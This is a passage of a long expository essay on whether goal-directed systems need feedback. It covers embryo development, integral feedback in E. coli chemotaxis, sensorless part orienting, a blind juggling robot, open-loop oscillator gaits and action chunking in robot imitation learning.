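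The "environment" in this argument is whatever surrounds the cell, and most of it lies inside the organism. P2, for example, is part of the worm but also part of EMS's environment. An embryo can therefore develop with almost no information from outside its shell while its cells depend on information from one another. A cell's surroundings can be quite specific. In *Tissue flow acts as a guidance cue for immune cell polarization*, researchers pressed migrating embryonic cells under glass to imitate the tissue that normally covers them. The cells moved faster and kept their direction better, but they did not fully reproduce the outward migration seen in the embryo, so pressure was evidently only part of what their natural surroundings supplied.

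Babcock and McShea add that scripted cells would be too fragile. Each cell would need advance instructions about where to go, what to become and when, and a single mistake would lead to many others. They compare this to a self-driving car with every turn programmed before the journey. The eight worm embryos that died after a misdirected division fit this prediction well.

Errors do not always grow, however. According to The Node, a website for developmental biologists, the flowers on one plant are nearly identical in size even though their cells grow and divide out of step. Averaging may be part of the explanation. If an organ has 10,000 cells whose sizes vary independently by 30 per cent, its total size varies by only 30/√10,000, or 0.3 per cent. No cell needs to measure anything, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the cells share. Tissue can also be insensitive to a force. A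 laboratory at the University of Cambridge found that cells in a fruit-fly embryo changed places at much the same speed despite the pull of a neighbouring tissue folding inwards. These examples weaken the general argument from fragility, but they do not suggest that any embryo follows a fixed programme throughout.

Even where a field provides guidance, it need not provide feedback. Suppose that a chemical spreads from the head end of an embryo and that its concentration at distance x is

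c(x) = c₀ · e^(−x/λ).

If cells form head tissue wherever the concentration exceeds a threshold θ, the head ends at x = λ · ln(c₀/θ). A cell that measures the concentration once, before its fate is set, has information about its position but not about the results of its own actions, like the snake that looks before it strikes. If the source produces three times too much, the boundary moves by λ · ln 3 (about 1.1λ), and nothing in this rule moves it back.

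Fruit flies use a protein called Bicoid in this way. Its λ is about 100 micrometres in an embryo about 500 micrometres long, so tripling the amount should move the boundary by more than a fifth of the embryo's length. Mothers with six copies of the gene instead of two produce embryos whose head region is initially too large, though the boundary shifts less than this simple formula predicts. Many of these embryos still become fairly normal larvae. In 1997, Rika Namba, Jonathan Minden and colleagues reported that extra cells died in the enlarged region. A later process therefore made the correction, not the gradient that had set the boundary.

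Babcock and McShea accept that genes make the fields, but argue that making a substance is not the same as guiding a cell. They also say that natural selection, and thus ultimately the organism's ecology, shaped the fields. Mayr could agree, since he held that selection produces the programme. Selection explains how the embryo came to have both genes and fields, but it does not show that only the fields carry information during development.

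An experiment from 1932 suggests that both surroundings and genes guide an embryo's development. Hans Spemann and Oscar Schotté moved skin from a frog embryo to the place where a newt embryo would form its mouth. The transplanted skin formed mouth parts, but they were the horny jaws and suckers of a frog tadpole, which a newt does not have. The surroundings determined which part of the body the skin would form, and the frog's genes determined what kind. Babcock and McShea themselves say that genes mainly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat, and this seems to be part of the guidance too.

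In *The Genomic Code* (2025), Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney criticise the programme metaphor and try to describe this shared control while keeping a special role for the genome. They compare the genome to a generative model, a neural network that can produce an image from a short list of numbers. DNA sequences influence how strongly proteins and genes act on one another, and together these influences shape the possible courses of development. Mitchell and Cheney liken the result to a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington made famous in 1957, in which a ball rolls down a hillside of branching valleys and returns to the valley floor after a small push. A genome could shape such a landscape without listing each step or containing a map of the adult. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't distinguish cells that sense an error from cells that their surroundings push back into place.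 Blocking the enzymes that seem to reshape the tadpole's face would be a good way to begin finding out which occurs there.

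## Bacteria: a set point that survives changes in the parts

Nobody yet knows whether a tadpole's tissues detect errors in the shape of its face. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is easier to study because biologists have identified the proteins that control its swimming and can change their amounts in a cell. Their experiments revealed a feedback loop that keeps working when its parts change. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of robustness requires feedback.

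### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by spinning several long filaments called flagella, which push the cell forward in a "run" of about a second. Then some of the motors that spin the filaments reverse, the filaments separate, and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second before starting another run in a new, random direction.

*Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of the Biocircuits online course, explains that the cell is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at two points. Instead, it responds to how the concentration changes as it swims. The cell tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as a food chemical, is rising, so runs towards the food last longer than runs away from it. Over many runs, this difference carries the cell up the gradient, even though it never steers. Its behaviour is closed loop, because each run changes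 what the receptors detect and so affects the timing of the next tumble.

This method would fail if the tumbling rate depended on the concentration itself, because a cell in a rich area would hardly tumble and would swim as far away from the food as towards it. *E. coli* avoids this by adapting. When the concentration rises and stays high, the tumbling rate drops, then returns to its old level within minutes. The cell can therefore respond to gradients across a 100,000-fold range of background concentrations.

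So the cell has two feedback loops, one that runs through its swimming and one inside the cell that restores the tumbling rate. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) distinguish them in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. They point out that the internal loop keeps the cell sensitive, but that this does not settle how other properties, such as the speed of adaptation, affect its navigation.

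### How the tumbling rate returns

Each receptor forms a complex with an enzyme called CheA and switches between an active and an inactive state. In the active state, CheA adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors and causes tumbling. When attractant binds to a receptor, the active state becomes less likely, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tumbles less.

Two other enzymes change the receptors more slowly. CheR attaches methyl groups, which make a receptor more likely to be active, and CheB removes them. A cell has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes, so CheR is almost always busy and works at a nearly constant rate. CheB works faster when more receptors are active.

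After a rise in attractant, fewer receptors are active, so CheB removes fewer methyl groups while CheR keeps adding them. As methyl groups accumulate, receptors become active again and CheB speeds up. The accumulation stops when removal matches addition. By then the extra methyl groups offset the extra attractant, and the cell tumbles as often as before.

For the return to be exact, the methyl groups must offset the attractant by precisely the right amount. Earlier models achieved this by assuming finely tuned reaction rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a way to do without the tuning. They assumed that CheR always works at full speed and that CheB acts only on active receptors. In the simplest version, the number of methylated receptors, M, changes at the rate

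dM/dt = V_R − V_B · A / (K + A),

where A is the receptors' activity, V_R and V_B are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. M stops changing when

A = K · V_R / (V_B − V_R).

The attractant concentration does not appear in this formula, so the activity returns to the same level, its set point, whatever the concentration. If K is 1, V_R is 1 and V_B is 3, the set point is 0.5. Changing the parts moves the set point, but the activity still returns to it. For example, doubling V_R raises the set point to 2, and the activity then returns to 2 after any change in attractant.

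Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model and randomly raised or lowered all its parameters by a factor of two. More than 80 per cent of the altered models stayed within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation.

### Changing the amount of CheR

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction in living cells. They engineered bacteria so that a chemical controlled how much CheR the cells made, added a large dose of attractant, and used a microscope to measure how often the cells tumbled. These are the results as Biocircuits read them from the published graphs. A precision of 1 means that the tumbling rate returned exactly to its old level:

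| CheR, relative to normal | Precision | Adaptation time (minutes) | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.65 |

As the CheR level rose 15-fold, the adaptation time fell 22-fold and the tumbling rate more than tripled. Precision stayed within 18 per cent of 1, which is exact adaptation, and did not rise or fall steadily with CheR. The scatter is too large to distinguish exact adaptation from a close approximation, but a mechanism that depended on fine tuning should have adapted much less precisely. Cells with no CheR did not tumble.

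The same model explains the older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ considerably in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt, yet all adapt. A cell has few CheR molecules, so their number varies by chance from one cell to the next. In the model, this variation changes a cell's set point and how fast the cell returns to it, but not whether it returns.

### Integral feedback

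Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised the mechanism as one that engineers use widely. An integral controller adds up the error over time and acts on the running total. If y is the output, y₀ the set point and z the running total, then

dz/dt = y₀ − y.

If the system settles into a steady state, z stops changing, so dz/dt = 0 and therefore y = y₀. The error is then zero, whatever the size of the disturbance or the other rates in the system. In *E. coli*, the methyl groups on the receptors act as the running total.

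A two-equation model in *Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* shows how this differs from ordinary feedback. With simple numbers for the rates, it becomes

dX/dt = Y − 2X + s, dY/dt = 1 − X.

Here X is the receptors' activity, Y represents the methyl groups, and s is the outside signal. Without a signal, X is 1 and Y is 2. When attractant changes s to −1, X would fall to 0.5 if Y stayed at 2. But Y rises as long as X is below 1, so the system settles only when Y is 3 and X is 1 again.

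If a correction proportional to the present error replaces the running total, so that Y = 2 + k(1 − X), then X settles at (1 + k)/(2 + k), which is 0.67 if k is 1 and 0.9 if k is 8. Stronger feedback reduces the error but cannot remove it, because without an error there would be no correction.

The derivation depends on several assumptions. The system must settle, but an integral controller that reacts too strongly can prevent this. The disturbance must be constant, or change slowly enough for the system to keep up. The running total must not leak away, and it must have room to grow. Receptors have only a few places for methyl groups, four in Barkai and Leibler's reference model, so a strong enough signal could fill them all. The controller must also measure the error correctly, as the loss of Ariane 501 showed.

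### Adaptation by feedforward

Yi and colleagues argued that robust, perfect adaptation requires integral control "in some form". A 2009 computer search by Ma and colleagues seems at first to contradict them. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* reports that the search covered all 19,683 ways in which three proteins can activate or inhibit one another and themselves, with 10,000 parameter sets tried for each. Only 395 networks adapted robustly, by a standard that accepted a close return to the original output as well as an exact one. All contained either negative feedback or an incoherent feedforward loop, in which the signal affects the output by two opposing routes.

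In the simplest feedforward circuit, each unit of signal immediately adds 1 unit to the output, and a slower molecule later subtracts q units, leaving a permanent error of 1 − q per unit of signal. If q is 0.99, a signal of 10 leaves an error of 0.1, and a signal of 10,000 leaves an error of 100. To keep the error below 1 unit for signals up to 100,000, the two effects would have to match to within one part in 100,000.

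A better design, worked out in *Systems Biology*, divides instead of subtracting. The signal u increases production of both the output z and a second molecule y, and y speeds up the removal of z. With every rate set to 1 and one intermediate step left out,

dy/dt = u − y, dz/dt = u − y · z.

At steady state y equals u, so z is 1 for any constant signal. If u doubles, z rises at first because the cell makes it twice as fast. Then y doubles too, removal catches up with production, and z returns to 1. z does not affect y at any point. Different rates would change the level to which z returns, but that level would still be the same for every signal, so the rates need not match. The reactions must have the right form, however. For example, y must break down in proportion to its amount, and z must be removed only by the reaction that depends on y.

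If another enzyme also removes z, at a rate of 0.1z, the steady level of z becomes u/(u + 0.1). This is 0.91 when u is 1 and 0.99 when u is 10, so adaptation is no longer exact. If that enzyme is ten times as active, z falls to 0.5 when u is 1, and y does not compensate because it depends only on u. A feedforward circuit can compensate only for changes in the signal it measures, whereas an integral controller that measured z could bring z back to 1.

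### Integral controllers built into cells

Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, tested a disturbance of this second kind in *E. coli*. They gave the bacteria a controller made of two proteins from another species, SigW and RsiW, which bind and inactivate each other one for one. The cell makes SigW at a rate μ set by the experimenters, and SigW switches on the gene for the regulated protein. The regulated protein makes the cell produce RsiW at a rate θ · y, where y is the amount of the regulated protein.

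Inactivation removes the two proteins in equal numbers, so it does not affect the difference between them. Leaving aside losses by other routes,

d(SigW − RsiW)/dt = μ − θ · y.

The difference is therefore a running total of the error, and y settles at μ/θ.

Aoki and colleagues then switched on an enzyme that destroys the regulated protein. They measured the protein's level by the glow of a fluorescent protein made alongside it, which the enzyme also destroys. In cells with the controller, the glow hardly changed in several conditions, while in cells with the feedback disconnected, it fell by more than 40 per cent in most conditions. In another experiment, the controller regulated a protein that the bacteria needed for growth. At one setting, these bacteria kept their growth rate when the temperature fell from 37 to 30 °C, while the growth of bacteria without the feedback slowed significantly.

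The controller adapted fully to the destructive enzyme only across about a threefold range of output levels, and the regulated cells tended to differ more from one another. The controller regulates the average over many cells, or over a long time in one cell, but individual cells can still fluctuate.

Leakage is a further difficulty, because growing cells dilute their contents and many molecules break down. If Y in the two-equation model loses 5 per cent of its amount per unit of time, the same attractant lowers the settled activity from 0.91 to 0.86, whereas a perfect integrator would have left it unchanged. *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* (2026) describes a remedy for mammalian cells called quasi-integral control, which adds up the error using reactions much faster than the decay, so that the leak has less effect.

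A molecule can also compensate for its own decay by promoting its own production. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation*, a computer study of networks in which proteins switch genes on and off, found that all the adapting networks based on negative feedback needed this self-promoting loop. If production and loss are both proportional to the molecule's amount, they balance only at a particular level of the output, so decay no longer disrupts the output's return to its set point.

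### The internal model principle

The general form of Yi and colleagues' claim predates the work on bacteria. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied linear systems that keep an output exactly regulated despite small changes in their parameters. They proved that such a system needs feedback from the regulated output and an internal model of whatever generates the outside signals. For a constant disturbance, this model is an integrator, which can hold any constant value once the error is zero.

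"Model" here means a part of the system that can produce the same signals, and it need not describe the world in any richer sense. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, calls the principle a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own assumptions. Some such assumption is needed, because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly but contains no model. Francis and Wonham's theorem excludes such a system by requiring regulation to survive changes in everything outside the controller. Sontag instead requires the output to react at first to a change in the signal, as the tumbling rate does. His theorem also covers some nonlinear systems.

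The difference between these assumptions resolves the apparent conflict with Ma's search. Subtracting the second feedforward equation from the first gives

d(y − z)/dt = y · (z − 1).

The quantity y − z is therefore a running total of the error in z, weighted by y. The equations contain an integrator in Sontag's sense, although no molecule stores this total. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) explains that the integral feedback guaranteed by the theorems may appear only after a change of variables. But the feedforward circuit fails Francis and Wonham's stricter requirement, because an extra enzyme acting on z ruins the regulation.

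Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, conclude that every network of chemical reactions capable of adaptation implements "a form of integral control", sometimes with several integrals working together. Their conclusion does not imply that every such network has a physical loop running back from its output. Aoki and colleagues proved that a controller made of chemical reactions must contain the arrangement they built from SigW and RsiW if it has to guarantee exact adaptation in any network, including an unknown one with random fluctuations. Without the random fluctuations, other designs can work too.

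A system therefore needs feedback from its output if it must return exactly to its set point despite a constant disturbance that nothing measures directly and despite changes in the parameters outside the controller. The theorems do not rule out control without feedback when a small error is acceptable or the disturbance is brief. The monkeys that could not feel their arms still pointed accurately after a short push, although a steady load would have shifted the arm's resting position.

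The theorems also don't define goals. They apply to any regulated quantity, and in *E. coli* that quantity is the activity that sets the tumbling rate. The cell could keep this activity perfectly steady even in water with no food.

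## Machines that reach a goal without sensing it

*E. coli* needs feedback to return its tumbling rate to the same level at every background concentration. A factory machine, by contrast, can turn parts the right way round without measuring anything, because pressing a part against a hard surface can bring it to rest in the right position.

Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, illustrates the idea with a mobile robot that starts at an unknown place in a square room. If the robot drives north for long enough, and then west for long enough, it ends up in the north-west corner. Provided it can hold a heading, these two timed commands work from anywhere in the room.

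Moulding and stamping machines often produce parts that point in all directions, and a factory has to line them up before assembly. Traditionally, a vibrating bowl shakes the parts up a spiral track, where pins and gaps make any part in the wrong position fall back and start again. Specialists design each track by trial and error, which can take months for a new part. In the 1980s, Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason studied a simpler device, a tray that tilts so that a part slides against its edges. They looked for a sequence of tilts that would leave the part in a single orientation wherever it started. Goldberg solved a similar problem for the parallel-jaw gripper, a common robot hand with two flat jaws.

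### Two squeezes for a rectangle

In a squeeze, the gripper turns to a chosen angle, closes its jaws as far as they will go and opens them again. Suppose a rectangle 3 units long and 2 wide lies between the jaws, and let θ be the angle between its long sides and the jaws. When both jaws first touch the rectangle, the distance between them is

d(θ) = 3 · |sin θ| + 2 · |cos θ|.

As the jaws close, the rectangle turns in whichever direction makes d smaller, until two of its sides lie flat against them. The distance d is greatest when θ is 56.3 degrees in either direction, the angle whose tangent is 3/2. A rectangle that starts within 56.3 degrees of the jaws therefore ends up lengthwise, with its long sides against them, and one that starts at any other angle ends up crosswise.

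After one squeeze, the rectangle is either lengthwise or crosswise. The gripper then turns by 45 degrees, which leaves the long sides at 45 degrees to the jaws, in one direction or the other. Because this is below 56.3 degrees, the second squeeze always brings the long sides against the jaws. The rectangle therefore reaches the same final position from every starting angle.

This fixed programme is plastic, and it also tolerates small knocks. The 45-degree angle is 11.3 degrees short of the critical angle, so a knock of up to 11.3 degrees between the squeezes does not change the result. A larger knock can leave the rectangle crosswise, and the gripper would not detect the mistake. Repeating both squeezes would correct it, because they work from any starting angle.

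No sequence of squeezes between two identical jaws can make a part face one particular direction, because two parts that start half a turn apart also finish half a turn apart. This does not matter for a rectangle, which looks the same after a half-turn, but it does for a part with a distinct front. Goldberg therefore says that squeezing orients a part only "up to symmetry". To remove this ambiguity, he had one jaw push the part some distance before the other closed on it. A pushed part turns so that its centre of mass moves closer to the pushing jaw, and the direction of the turn depends on which way the part is facing. A part shaped like a house with a pointed roof needed three of these push-and-squeeze actions to reach a single orientation.

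### Why every polygon has a solution

Goldberg proved that a suitable sequence of squeezes exists for every flat part with straight sides. The proof works backwards from the last squeeze. Suppose the gripper has a sequence that brings every starting angle in a range h degrees wide to one final angle. To handle a wider range, it needs an extra squeeze at the beginning that narrows that range to less than h degrees.

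Let s(θ) be the part's angle after a squeeze that starts at θ. Two parts that start h degrees apart finish s(θ + h) − s(θ) apart. Increasing θ by one full symmetry period increases s by the same amount, so the average of this difference over all θ is exactly h. If every pair finishes exactly h apart, then h is itself a symmetry period, and the existing sequence already orients the part up to symmetry. Otherwise, some pair finishes less than h apart, and the gripper can handle a slightly wider range, because s changes only in steps and stays constant between them. The argument then repeats with the wider range. A polygon has a finite number of steps, so the process must end.

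The last squeeze of the rectangle works for any angle within a 112.6-degree range. The squeeze before it narrows a 180-degree range to 90 degrees, which fits within the 112.6 with 11.3 degrees to spare on each side.

Yui-Bin Chen and Doug Ierardi later proved that the number of squeezes grows at most in proportion to the number of sides. Other devices can also orient parts without sensing them. *Computing Fence Designs for Orienting Parts*, by Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues, shows that a series of fixed fences along a conveyor belt can orient any polygonal part. *Mechanical Parts Orienting*, by Erdmann, Mason and Vanecek (1993), describes how to plan a series of table tilts that minimises uncertainty about the position of a solid part with flat faces.

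Goldberg's proof for squeezing assumes that the jaws have no friction, touch the part at the same moment and close slowly. The version with a push does not require simultaneous contact. On two real robots, this version worked as predicted in almost all trials with two test parts. Occasionally a part failed to turn fully during the push, and Goldberg suspected that the push was too short or that his estimate of the centre of mass was wrong. The programme also depends on the positions of the part's corners, which somebody supplied in advance. The same squeezes could leave a part of another shape at several angles.

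### How much a measurement can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated the most that feedback can add to a fixed programme. They measured uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible state and the sum runs over all the states. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. They proved that

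ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Here ΔH_closed is the uncertainty that a closed-loop controller removes, ΔH_open is the most that open-loop control can remove, and I is the information the controller's measurements give about the state. Each bit of measurement therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best fixed programme could.

Suppose a part is equally likely to face north, east, south or west. Each direction has a probability of 1/4, so the uncertainty is 4 · (1/4) · 2 = 2 bits. If the robot can turn the part only by quarter-turns, a fixed programme cannot reduce this uncertainty. These moves are one-to-one, which means that different starting directions always lead to different final directions. The four directions are still equally likely after any number of turns, so ΔH_open is zero.

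A sensor that detects only whether the part lies north–south or east–west gives the robot 1 bit of information. The robot can then turn an east–west part clockwise by a quarter-turn and leave a north–south part alone. The part ends up facing north or south with equal probability, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. To make the part face north every time, the robot needs a sensor that distinguishes all four directions, which provides 2 bits.

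A squeeze can do better because it takes several starting positions to the same final position. Suppose a squeeze turns north- and east-facing parts to the north, and south- and west-facing parts to the south. This removes 1 bit without a sensor. Further squeezes can't remove the other bit, because parts half a turn apart stay half a turn apart. The robot could instead measure which way the part faces and turn it round if necessary, which takes exactly the 1 bit that the bound requires. It could also use a push that brings both remaining positions to north, so that the fixed programme removes both bits and no sensor could remove more.

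Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers. The measurement narrows down the possible states, and the controller applies one action to all that remain. With the one-bit sensor above, for instance, the robot has one fixed action for east–west parts and another for north–south parts.

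If small errors grow, the system's state becomes more uncertain under even the best fixed programme, so ΔH_open is negative. On the ridge, where the cart's error grows by 10 per cent per step, the range of places where the cart might be widens by log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits, at each step. To keep the cart near the line, a controller must get at least that much information per step, on average, from its measurements. If it measures only every 24 steps, each measurement must supply about 3.3 bits, enough to narrow the cart's position to a tenth of the possible range. In the trough, the range shrinks by about 0.15 bits per step without any measurement. Touchette and Lloyd applied the same reasoning to chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow on average at every step. If all the available actions leave the system chaotic, no fixed programme can hold it near a chosen point.

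When a process brings many starting states to the same end state, the system loses entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that entropy to reappear in the controller or the surroundings. A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom only because friction turns its motion into heat.

The bound concerns removing uncertainty, which is only part of reaching a goal. A machine that leaves every part facing south has removed all the uncertainty, but it has failed if the parts should face north.

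### A paddle that cannot sense its ball

*Design and Analysis of a Blind Juggling Robot* (Reist and D'Andrea, 2012) describes a machine that bounces a free ball up to 2 metres high without measuring where it is. A motor moves an aluminium paddle up and down in a repeating pattern. The paddle's curved surface and its acceleration when it hits the ball keep the ball in play.

The paddle has to be rising but slowing down when it meets the ball. A ball that has gone too high comes back late, meets a slower paddle and receives a weaker hit. A ball that has not gone high enough comes back early and receives a stronger one. For a ball that moves only vertically, the condition for stability follows from the laws of motion. Let τ be how late the ball arrives and u how much too fast it then leaves the paddle. At the next bounce, these errors become

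τ′ = τ + (1 + e) · u/g, u′ = e² · u + (1 + e) · a · τ′,

where e is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps when it bounces off a stationary surface, g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the paddle's acceleration at impact. Small errors die away if

−2g · (1 + e²)/(1 + e)² < a < 0.

If e is 0.8, the paddle must be slowing by less than about 9.9 metres per second squared for errors to shrink. If it slows at half of g, the errors swing back and forth but shrink by about a fifth per bounce, so roughly a tenth remains after ten bounces. A timing error persists if the paddle moves at constant speed, as on the flat floor, and grows if the paddle is speeding up, as on the ridge. Kulchenko and Todorov (2011), in *First-exit model predictive control of fast discontinuous dynamics*, mention earlier research showing that people bouncing a ball on a paddle also hit it while the paddle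 is slowing down.

The curve of the paddle corrects sideways errors, because a ball that lands off centre hits a slight slope that directs it back towards the middle. Suppose the ball bounces to a height H, friction is negligible, and the centre of the paddle has a radius of curvature R. A ball that lands a distance x off centre gets a sideways push that moves it back by 8Hx/R during the next flight. If R is less than 2H, these pushes are too strong and the ball swings further out until it is lost. For a bounce of 2 metres, R must be more than 4 metres, so the paddle has to be almost flat.

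Without friction, the ball would keep swinging equally far from side to side. Friction with the paddle can damp this motion, but it also makes the ball spin. Reist and D'Andrea therefore included spin in their analysis, tracking nine properties of the ball from one bounce to the next. They chose the curve and the acceleration so that small errors would shrink and random variations would disturb the ball as little as possible.

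The ball's motion is stable only against small errors. A ball that bounces 2 metres high spends almost 1.3 seconds in the air, so a sideways speed of only 10 centimetres per second carries it nearly 13 centimetres between bounces. If that takes it past the paddle's edge, the ball is lost. A large timing error can also make the machine fail, because the ball may arrive when the paddle is no longer slowing down. A later version had four paddles and four balls, and Gizmodo reported that the balls slowly drifted until the machine missed one.

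A robot that can see the ball has more ways to recover. Kulchenko and Todorov's robot used cameras to locate a table-tennis ball 240 times a second, and it replanned its paddle's movement about 100 times a second. The paddle could not tilt and could move only within a cylinder 36 centimetres wide. Even so, the robot recovered from a wide range of disturbances and could bounce two balls at once, though the balls occasionally collided. Kulchenko and Todorov claimed that no earlier ball-bouncing work came close to theirs in recovering from large disturbances, but they did not test their robot side by side with earlier machines.

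Make's *“Blind Juggler” bounces ball without sensory input* describes the paddle's curved surface and uneven acceleration as "a built-in form of feedback". But the paddle, like the cart in the trough, does the same thing whatever the error, and would keep moving without the ball.

### Walking with sine waves

A walking robot can also follow a fixed rhythm, although it may fall over if something pushes it. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, took their inspiration from the nerve circuits that produce rhythmic movements in animals. They gave each joint of a simulated body a target angle

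qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

For joint i, aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ is its midpoint and φᵢ is its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed when the sine is positive, to swing the leg, and at another the rest of the time, when the foot is meant to be on the ground. All the joints use the same two speeds. The formula uses no measurements, so a computer can calculate all the target angles before the robot takes a step.

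An optimisation program chose the numbers by trying many combinations and comparing their total scores. This is feedback between runs, like the gunner's correction between shots. Raffin and colleagues compared the result with several methods of reinforcement learning, including PPO and SAC, which train closed-loop policies. Each method had a million steps of training, and these were its average scores:

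| Simulated body | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators performed about as well as PPO overall, with roughly 1/800 as many parameters. SAC used 27,000 times as many parameters as the oscillators and scored 2 to 4.5 times as high on every body except the swimmer. PPO's scores for the hopper and the walker are identical, including their margins of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

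The timing of the joints matters for some bodies. When Raffin and colleagues removed the differences in timing between the joints, the swimmer's score fell from 356 to −82. When the two parts of the hopper's cycle had to run at the same speed, its score fell from 1,241 to 986.

The researchers expected the oscillators to work for the swimmer, but were surprised that they also worked for the hopper and the walker, because balancing seems to require feedback. However, the standard scoring for the ant, hopper and walker includes a point for every step on which the body has not fallen. A full run has 1,000 steps, so a score of about 1,240 may involve little forward movement. Staying upright for long on a fixed rhythm would still be an achievement, because it would mean that the rhythm and the body together keep small errors from growing.

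The joints did use feedback, however. A separate controller at each joint measured its angle and speed and turned it towards the target angle, using much the same rule that kept the Saturn V pointing in the scripted direction. Raffin and colleagues regard these controllers as part of the robot, because real robots usually accept target positions as commands. They noticed that the torques also followed a regular cycle and suggested that further sine waves might replace the joint controllers, but they did not try this.

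### Faulty sensors, pushes and a real robot

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted the first of the sensor readings that the neural networks received, by adding random noise to it or fixing it at zero or 5. SAC's scores fell quickly, and PPO's also fell, but less. The oscillators kept their full scores because they did not use the reading. The joint controllers did not depend on the faulty signal either. In the code published for the swimmer, they take the joint angles directly from the simulation.

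The performance of a version of SAC trained with noise on this sensor dropped much less, because it had learned to ignore the reading. The task evidently didn't require the reading, but the ordinary version had come to depend on it during training, when the sensor was always accurate.

The oscillators' scores fell when the disturbance was physical, a force of 5 newtons that the researchers applied in random directions about 50 times per run. They acknowledge that open-loop control cannot recover from a fall, and that a robot needs feedback to stay stable in changing conditions or to follow a particular goal.

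The last test used a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with eight joints and springs between its motors and legs. Both methods had been trained only in simulation, to move forward as fast as possible for five seconds. In simulation, SAC averaged 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, SAC averaged 0.04 metres per second and the oscillators 0.36, the fastest walking gait recorded for that robot. The oscillators had fewer than 25 adjustable parameters.

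SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which worked in a simulation that left out the dynamics of the motors. On the real robot, they produced jerky movements and could have damaged the motors. The oscillators could not learn to do this, because a sine wave is smooth whatever its settings. The result shows the value of building a suitable rhythm into the controller, but it is weaker evidence about feedback, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately trained SAC without randomisation. They did not vary the simulated robot or its surroundings during training, so the policy never had to cope with a robot that behaved differently from the simulated one.

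Engineers who train walking policies for real robots commonly randomise friction, weight and the shape of the ground between simulated runs, and push the simulated robot as it walks. The policy then has to use sensor readings to adapt to the current conditions. Raffin and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning had already handled harder walking problems than theirs, including those in a 2022 study by Takahiro Miki and colleagues, whose four-legged robot completed a hiking route in the Alps. By 2025, closed-loop policies trained in simulation had also taken two-legged robots across stepping stones and narrow beams, and kept them upright when people pushed them. A fixed rhythm would be of little use on stepping stones or beams, since each foot has to land on a solid surface.

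In 2018, Atil Iscen and colleagues showed that a learned policy can build on a fixed rhythm. Their policy adjusts a robot's built-in pattern of leg movements according to what the robot senses.

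## Robot arms that act in short unmonitored bursts

Robot arms that learn from demonstrations usually combine a fixed programme with feedback. The arm's control policy computes the next half-second or so of movements from an observation of the scene, and the arm carries them out before the policy receives another observation. Giving the policy a new observation before every movement often makes the robot much worse at its task.

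Most of these policies come from behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to copy demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, often 50 times or more, while a computer records each observation o and the action a that the person chose. In the simplest version, the network learns to predict one action from the present observation. With action chunking, it predicts k actions from a single observation,

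o(t) → a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+k−1),

and the robot executes some or all of them before the policy looks again. The robot runs open loop within each chunk and closed loop from one chunk to the next, like the cart on the ridge that measured its error every 24 steps.

Chunks give a slow network time to compute, but they also help in simulations that pause while the policy computes, so speed is not the only reason to use them. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues reported that a policy that took a new observation before every action failed completely, while one that used chunks did reasonably well. Nearly every large robot policy since then has used chunks, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*.

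### Single-step policies with unlimited data

The failure might be due to a shortage of demonstrations, since many experiments use only 50 to 300 per task. Park and Levine (2026) removed this limit in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* by replacing the human demonstrator with a script. The script moves a simulated arm along smooth, randomly chosen paths, varies its grip and speed, and occasionally makes a mistake and recovers from it. The simulation can produce up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on a constant stream of new examples.

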